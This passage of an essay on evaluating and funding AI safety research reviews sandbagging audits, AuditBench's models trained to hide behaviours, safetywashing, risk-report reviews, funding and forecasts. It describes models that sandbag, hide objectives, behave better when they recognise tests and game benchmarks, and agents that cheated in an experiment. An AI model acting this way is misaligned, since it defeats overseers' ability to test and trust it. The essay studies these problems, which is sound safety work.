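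The auditing game showed that people could uncover a model's hidden objective if they had enough access. But Anthropic used only one model, so we can't estimate from the result how often auditors would succeed. The teams also weren't given any models without a hidden objective, so the game couldn't show whether they would raise false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models to a game in which auditors look for sandbagging, where a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Under rules set in advance, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% suspicious of any innocent model, and give evidence that a referee could follow, to win.

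The auditors lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of five right. Taylor and colleagues had also run an easier trial game, but they say ten models and one team of auditors are too few for any statistical guarantee.

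In experiments, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer always restored its full performance, so the technique is promising for removing sandbagging before a test. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because some models that weren't sandbagging improved too. A claim that the technique "works against sandbagging" would hide that difference.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger set of cases in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then questioned each model, either in ordinary chat alone or with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

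With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, and needed no access to the audited model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little help. A method that altered activations to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent used some of these tools too little, could not always separate useful clues from noise, and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. Researchers who had only tested the tools alone would have had evidence that they worked, and might easily have reported a practical benefit.

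Each tool's score comes from 896 audits, because the agent examined every model 16 times. But repeating an audit mostly measures how much the agent's results vary by chance, and does not add new kinds of flaw. By the formula above, detecting a gap of 22.5 points would take about 73 independent cases per tool. AuditBench has 56 models, which are not fully independent because they share 14 behaviours and one original model. Testing every tool on the same models partly compensates for this shortfall, so the best tool's large lead is probably real, but differences of a point or two are meaningless.

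Results also varied widely between models. The best tool exceeded 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confessing, most of the advantage disappeared. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that becomes misaligned by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models and seem to have included those 12 in the overall scores, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench, like Anthropic's first game, could not measure false alarms on models without one.

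### Safety scores that rise with capability

A test with plenty of cases and a fair baseline can still measure the wrong thing. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Safety asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. For each of many language models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

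Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, rose as models became more capable. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores as progress in safety without having done any safety research. They called this "safetywashing". Not every benchmark had this problem. On tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores.

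A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that knows more may tell users fewer falsehoods, which benefits them whatever the cause. But the improvement would probably have come anyway, so it is not evidence that a safety method worked. Researchers can control for capability by comparing similarly capable models, or the same model with and without the safety method.

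They can also design tests that separate the two. Ren and another group of colleagues did this for honesty in a 2025 benchmark called MASK. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else. A mistaken answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted the model's belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which an ordinary test of truthfulness could have hidden.

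MASK doesn't account for every way capability can raise a safety score. More capable models are also better at recognising tests, and may behave well for that reason. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

### How Anthropic concluded that the risk was low

Anthropic now has to judge real models with measures like these. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The previous rating had been "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

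One step in Anthropic's argument is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all share the same weakness.

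Anthropic's latest tests and its experience with earlier models may share a weakness. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, both could be misleading, because that experience rests partly on similar tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. In March, METR (2026) had already questioned whether an earlier alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly for the same reason.

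In October METR published an outside review of this part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

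A correct conclusion can therefore rest on weak measures. If Anthropic's tests would give much the same results whether or not a model was dangerous, good results are weak evidence that it is safe. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

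The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also gets weaker with each new model, and tests of those abilities are becoming less informative. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, models scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's own best tests of this kind that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

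In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research lacked adequate support. METR had much more access to private data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold can't give much warning if well-informed people are unsure whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. It may have had good reasons, but such changes make it harder to compare reports.

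### Exploration and gaming

Ngo's worry that DeepMind's approach discourages basic research applies to any fixed test. One answer is to keep a separate budget for exploratory work and judge it differently. Researchers who say they are looking for something interesting and may find nothing are not overpromising, so they do not need a threshold until they claim that their method detects deception or someone else starts relying on it to do so. Exploratory work still needs basic controls, such as repeating the analysis on a random network, because a false discovery can mislead other researchers even if nobody promised anything.

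Fixed tests also encourage gaming, whether in good faith, as with autoencoders' reconstruction scores, or blatantly, as with the agents that cheated in Anthropic's experiment. Song and colleagues recommend keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time to make gaming harder. An independent group could publish some cases for practice and keep others hidden for the final comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues released all their models, which lets anyone check their work but also lets future teams tune their methods to the same 56 cases. Hidden tests also become less useful with every attempt, because a team that submits a hundred versions and reports the best score will look better than it is, even if it never sees the questions. The group running the test therefore has to limit the number of entries.

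Changing the tasks regularly makes them harder to game and replaces those that have become too easy for models. But scores from different years are then no longer comparable, since a rise could simply mean that the new tasks were easier. Rerunning the old baseline on each new set largely solves this, because researchers can then track a method's lead over the baseline instead of its raw score. The new tasks need to differ in kind as well as in detail. Taylor and colleagues' auditors caught all but one of the sandbagging models in a trial game where the other team had made little effort to fool them, then failed when that team tried harder.

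## Allocating researchers and money

Fixed tests help funders decide when to stop a project, but funders also have to decide how many kinds of project to support. They now have to make that decision quickly, because philanthropic spending on AI safety has roughly tripled in a year.

### Who works on what

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety that year and another 500 on non-technical work. The total in 2022 was about 400.

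Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives estimates for individual research agendas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, so the estimates are rough.

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training and prompts | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Filters and monitors that block harmful use | Over 100 |
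| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Extracting knowledge that models don't state | 20–40 |

The first row includes company staff who train commercial models, so the rows add up to more than 600. The wide ranges make it hard to tell which work is neglected. AI control would badly need more people if it had five, but might not if it had fifty.

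Arb Research also estimated the share of staff working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The highest estimate was under 5% and the lowest under 1%.

### Who pays for it

The next table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Many are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders also give through one another.

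| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
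| Total | About 570 | About 1,850 |

Most of the growth is in money actually committed, at least at the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $351 million to technical safety research, security and training people for the field in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much less certain, because by November the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants.

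There are also fewer independent sources of money than the table suggests. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year, and he helps fund Lightcone Commons.

Governments spend much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has £27 million for its Alignment Project. Of this, £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government press release from February 2026. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round and funded 60 projects. It says grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

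These figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they generally don't publish. Funders also rarely break down their totals by research agenda, so it is harder to tell which agendas get the money than which ones researchers work on.

### What is known about Anthropic's money

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of the new wealth could reach charities.

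Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but Anthropic has not said when the fund will start giving money away. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme. TechCrunch estimated they had pledged $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion more. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they aren't legally binding.

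The totals change with the share price. Excluding the founders' pledges, they came to about $136 billion at the offer price and $144 billion at the 23 November price.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Canelakes lists donations already under way, including $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, but none for alignment research. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) found that charities working on poverty and animal welfare were preparing for the same money.

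Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, is often asked about a forecast that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumes donors give away 10% of their assets every year. Asked in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) how large Coefficient itself might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea".

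Safety organisations would therefore be unwise to hire people based on these hopes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will shrink too. Having more donors would not remove this risk if they all hold Anthropic shares.

### Why fast money encourages overpromising

Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, not money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its AI team, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams have 43 people by Manifund's count, so $1 billion comes to about $23 million per person.

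To keep up, Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the investigator's. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety. There is good reason to move quickly, because organisations need time to hire and good researchers may take other jobs while they wait. But a new institute has no results to examine, so a funder in a hurry has to rely heavily on the founder's reputation and plans.

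Coefficient also encourages the organisations it supports to propose bigger budgets. It says that it still turns down many good proposals and puts impact ahead of giving out money. But applicants may learn that ambitious proposals win funding, as applicants did in the competition that produced the Human Brain Project. Once they have hired dozens of people for an ambitious plan, they need it to look successful when the grant comes up for renewal.

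One commenter on the recruitment post doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. He had worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators spend a month or two on a round and direct millions of dollars. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient replied that some organisations were waiting for an investigation, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. The new staff would spend much of their time identifying missing projects and finding people to start them.

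Funders that think of projects and recruit founders for them may well be doing valuable work, but this creates another risk of overpromising. A funder that has also paid for such a project will find it harder to admit that it has failed, so somebody else should judge whether the project continues.

### Ten agendas and one assumption

More money usually means more projects, but extra projects help much less if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a funder supports ten research agendas, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

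Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning shows what it is really planning. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%

The funder would see no difference if it assessed the agendas one at a time. The table below shows what happens when the funder divides the agendas equally among several independent assumptions, each 50% likely to be true.

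| Independent assumptions | Chance of at least one success with 10 agendas | With 20 agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 69% |
| 5 | 63% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 86% |

Doubling the number of agendas from ten to twenty, when all share one assumption, raises the chance of success by only four percentage points. Splitting the original ten between two assumptions raises it by eleven, at no extra cost. With a single assumption, the chance cannot exceed 50%, even with a thousand agendas.

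Adding variety can still lower the overall chance of success if the added agendas are much less promising. Ten fully independent agendas would each need about a 5.7% chance of success to match the 45% chance that at least one of ten agendas sharing an assumption succeeds. If the only way to add variety is to fund ideas with a 2% chance, the funder should stay with the agendas that share an assumption.

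The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. If safety requires two particular agendas to succeed, a shared assumption makes that more likely. The chance that both succeed is 1% for two independent agendas with a 10% chance each, and 2% if they share the assumption (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). This matters for alignment because a company may need both a way to train a model safely and a way to check that the training worked.

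Nobody knows the real probabilities, but funders can ask applicants what would have to be true for their work to matter, then add up the money that depends on each assumption. This could reveal that thirty projects with different names depend on the same two or three assumptions. Many evaluations, for example, rely on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Arb Research lists a dozen or so assumptions behind the largest agenda in its review, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice.

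### How fields get stuck

Researchers don't naturally spread out across different assumptions. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field, while papers by outsiders increased by about 8%. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

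Few of the eminent scientists had been in a position to block newcomers directly, for example by editing journals or sitting on grant committees. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge them, but fewer outsiders came in where the dead scientist's collaborators held such positions. An 8% increase is modest, and citations don't prove that an idea is right, but the study is still good evidence that a leading group can discourage useful work without intending to.

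AI safety has some of the same features, since it is a small field with one dominant funder. An earlier version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July 2026, noted that the big funders had all long been in the field, apart from the OpenAI Foundation. The Alignment Project looks like a useful exception, because its 60 projects include work in mathematics and economics. But grants to newcomers won't add much variety if established researchers choose only those who agree with them.

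Old agendas can also persist after the reasons for them have weakened. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, finds that they rarely die out and more often get absorbed or fade into the background. Outsiders can't easily tell from the amount of work on an agenda whether it is stuck, because some of that work may be finding out what is wrong with it. DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, yet Arb Research listed 44 outputs on these and similar methods for the year, more than for reverse-engineering networks. Some of the 44 criticized autoencoders, including the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

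### What ARIA stopped

A stage gate makes it easier to stop, because everyone knows in advance when the decision will come. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, used something close to one in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. People write a precise model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and state what counts as safe. An AI system then proposes a solution and a proof that the solution is safe, and a simpler program checks the proof.

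ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, AI systems that could use the tools, and practical applications. For the AI systems, it planned to give £18 million to a single new organisation. It first paid several teams to develop full proposals, so it could compare them before committing the £18 million.

In late 2025 ARIA decided not to fund the new organisation, because general-purpose AI models had improved so quickly that it no longer thought specialised ones were the best use of the money. It chose to broaden the mathematical tools instead. The programme continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* says its teams include experts in category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification).

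ARIA had planned the decision point, but it stopped because circumstances had changed, not because the teams had failed a test. A project can meet every milestone after the reason for doing it has disappeared, so at each decision point funders should check whether its main assumption still holds as well as whether it has made progress.

The timing also limited the damage. The teams lost the work they had put into their proposals, but ARIA had not yet paid anyone to hire a large staff. If ARIA had created the organisation first, it would have had to close it or find other work for it. One decision can't show that stage gates generally work, and it is too early to know whether ARIA's new plan is better than the old one.

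### When an agenda shrinks

Researchers will resist ending a research agenda if they expect to lose their jobs. For years, many candidate-gene researchers had little else to move to, and alignment researchers could end up in a similar position. Admitting a failure is easier when the next job is already secure, as it was when DeepMind moved its interpretability team to new problems.

People who have trained sparse autoencoders know how to record a model's activations, alter them and run controlled experiments, and these skills transfer well to monitoring and audits. A mathematician who has spent five years on the theory of ideal agents may need much longer to retrain for experimental work, so a different theoretical agenda may be a better move.

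Several funders pay people to change careers, but mainly to bring them into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, took over Coefficient Giving's career-development programme in September 2026. It offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Funders could offer similar grants to researchers already in the field who want to leave a failing agenda.

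Such grants would cost much less than keeping the agenda going. At $200,000 per person a year, six months of support for a ten-person team would cost $1 million. In return, the funder could ask the team to publish its negative results and leave its software and data in a usable state. MIRI left few such records of its secret research. If other researchers rely on the team's tools, someone also has to pay to maintain them, as the funding gap at EBRAINS showed.

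A funder can close in an orderly way. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to individual researchers, announced in August 2026 that it would close. It set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and about $0.9 million to start a successor.

### The case for concentrating on the best bet

Some researchers think the field has no time for a varied portfolio. If AI overtakes human experts within two or three years, an agenda that needs ten years will produce its results too late. Dividing money and people among many agendas could also leave each too small to succeed. A large experiment may need expensive computing power and a full team, so half the budget might produce much less than half the result.

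The Human Genome Project supports this argument because its goal was clear enough for a large, coordinated effort, while the Human Brain Project's was not. Alignment has problems of both kinds. A funder can reasonably concentrate money on building a large set of test models with hidden flaws, but it has much less reason to spend everything on one theory of how to align a superintelligence.

Putting all the money into one agenda can also be the better choice in the portfolio calculation. If it raised that agenda's chance of success from 10% to 50%, the funder would do better than with ten agendas that share an assumption, though worse than with ten independent ones. But if the favoured agenda depends on an assumption that is only 50% likely to be true, no budget can raise its chance above 50%, and reaching 50% would require it to be certain to succeed whenever the assumption held. The case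 for concentrating the money therefore depends on how sure the funder is about the assumption.

Short timelines are also an uncertain assumption. If a slow agenda has a 50% chance of having enough time, and a 20% chance of succeeding if it does, its overall chance of success is 10%, the same as each of the ten agendas above. It would succeed only if there was no need to rush. AI agents might also speed up some slow agendas, at least where the agents have a clear score to improve.

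Coefficient Giving does some of both. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. The grant is large, but it is less than a sixth of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

Funding a few unusual agendas is cheap relative to the money available. Ten of them at $2 million each would cost about 2% of Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026. Experienced researchers are much scarcer than money, so the argument for concentration applies more to them. A funder could reasonably encourage most experienced researchers to work on the best current ideas, while paying newcomers and the few experts who disagree to work on something else.

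## Keeping credibility with funders and policymakers

Funders will keep funding unusual ideas only if they still trust researchers after some of the usual ideas have failed. That seems a good reason to promise less, though the claim that overpromising harms a field is less obvious than it sounds.

### What overpromising costs

There is plenty of evidence that overpromising benefits researchers. Timothy O'Leary doubts that the Human Brain Project would have been funded without an extravagant goal. Francis Collins became director of the NIH in 2009, when his forecasts for 2010 already looked doubtful, and governments went on to fund larger genomic programmes. Careful promises don't guarantee funding, since the BRAIN Initiative reached several technical goals and still lost more than half its budget.

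But these fields might have received as much funding if they had promised less, and fields that disappeared are missing from the comparison. British AI research lost most of its funding after a review that criticized inflated predictions. The Human Brain Project's promises damaged its credibility, according to its mediators, and it raised much less money than planned, though partly for other reasons.

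*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* suggests that psychology could lose public support when scientists give journalists overstated accounts, the public believes them, and organisations build programmes on them that then fail. Its examples include diversity programmes that rely partly on research into stereotype threat and implicit bias, which it considers dubious or at best controversial. The paper does not measure how much public support psychology has lost.

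In most of these cases, the promise benefited the person who made it before it harmed the field. The harm was greatest at Edinburgh, where one funder dominated, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety.

### Experiments on admitting error

Researchers often fear that admitting a mistake will ruin their reputation. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists about imaginary cases in which a finding failed to replicate. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would harm someone's reputation. Admitting the error also did less harm than refusing to admit it.

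*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. People's opinions of a scientist depended more on how the scientist worked and responded to a replication than on whether the original result was true. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. However, the researchers surveyed expected the scientist with exciting results to get more rewards.

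In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) ran two studies with 702 people in total. Participants trusted researchers more, and were more willing to engage with science, when the researchers criticised their own work and intended to reform it. The second study showed that most of the difference came from lower ratings of researchers who did not criticise themselves, so self-criticism may protect trust more than it builds it. Committing to reforms helped and rejecting them hurt, whatever the size of the reforms.

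News about a whole field's failures, however, may lower trust in it. In 2021 Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson reported an experiment in which about 4,500 American adults read different kinds of news stories about science. Stories that highlighted problems lowered trust in scientists. Admitting a failure may therefore make a researcher look better while the resulting headlines make the field look worse, but keeping quiet protects the field only if nobody else finds the problem.

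These results apply only loosely to officials and donors. The participants had no stake in the scientists they were judging and no budget to divide. A minister who has publicly backed a programme also has a reputation to protect, and may not welcome candour. Admitting that one finding failed to replicate is also much less serious than admitting that a four-year programme failed. The surveys are decent evidence that honesty won't disgrace a researcher, but they don't show that it will get a grant renewed. The researchers' belief that exciting work gets more rewards is probably a better guide to renewal decisions.

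### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

AI safety researchers make two kinds of promise to officials and donors. They warn of dangers, sometimes with dates, and they say that a particular model or company is safe enough.

In *AI 2027*, the best-known dated warning, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were later. The table shows how two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

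| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasters published a new model in December 2025. Several newspapers then exaggerated the change by comparing its median with the year previously given as most likely. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* presented the later dates as reassuring. Some newspapers also wrote, wrongly, that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. But the forecasters had put that year in the title and, as they acknowledge, had not reported their medians very prominently. This is close to Intemann's point that a writer can mislead by leaving things out.

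In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

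The sharp change came on 10 November, five days after METR published an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI itself causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model in August, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

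Much about this revision looks honest. The old forecasts are still public, the dates have moved in both directions, and the forecasters published how badly their model had missed. They also had a specific reason to revise, because METR's estimate bears directly on an assumption in their December model. That model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), had put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because the forecasters had come to expect less help from AI before then.

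However, the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, a figure Lifland and colleagues also use for May 2026, and there would have been little reason for alarm. They say the current speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, but this can't be compared with February's grade of 65%, which covered many measures. Grading the same measures again would show whether progress as a whole is ahead of the scenario or behind it.

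The main milestone has also changed, from automated coding in April and August to automated research in November. The forecasters define each one carefully, but an official could easily mistake a change in the milestone for a change in the predicted date. In the November post, the forecasters also call for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development. That gives readers a reason to want someone else to track the forecast's accuracy, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

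The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries some people are overreacting. He also thinks many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their accelerating research for months.

AI companies also make forecasts with specific dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for more precision and intermediate steps. The post supplied a definition that made the forecast testable and put the chance of it coming true at about 6%. That estimate predates November's evidence, and readers will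 be able to check the forecast within months.

### What outside assessors may publish

Reassurance is harder to check than a dated forecast, because the company giving it usually holds the evidence. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

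Anthropic has since given assessors more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Anthropic can redact METR's reports but can't veto them, whereas it could veto the review of its August risk report by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

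In the first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The November forecasts used by people calling for a pause therefore depend partly on evidence that officials outside the company can't examine.

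On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors whose terms were narrower than Altman's promise. The table gives the terms for three of them.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
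| Transluce | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals to monitor and debug training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR, the fourth, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

The limit on internal-only models is serious, because companies use their newest systems internally before the public sees them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also tell the public what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused the request.

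The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also let Apollo publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

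Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

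Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited credible assessors at all, but he thinks it has not kept Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by announcing a limited pilot in September. It had the means to keep both Altman's promise and its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team.

### How the International AI Safety Report states uncertainty

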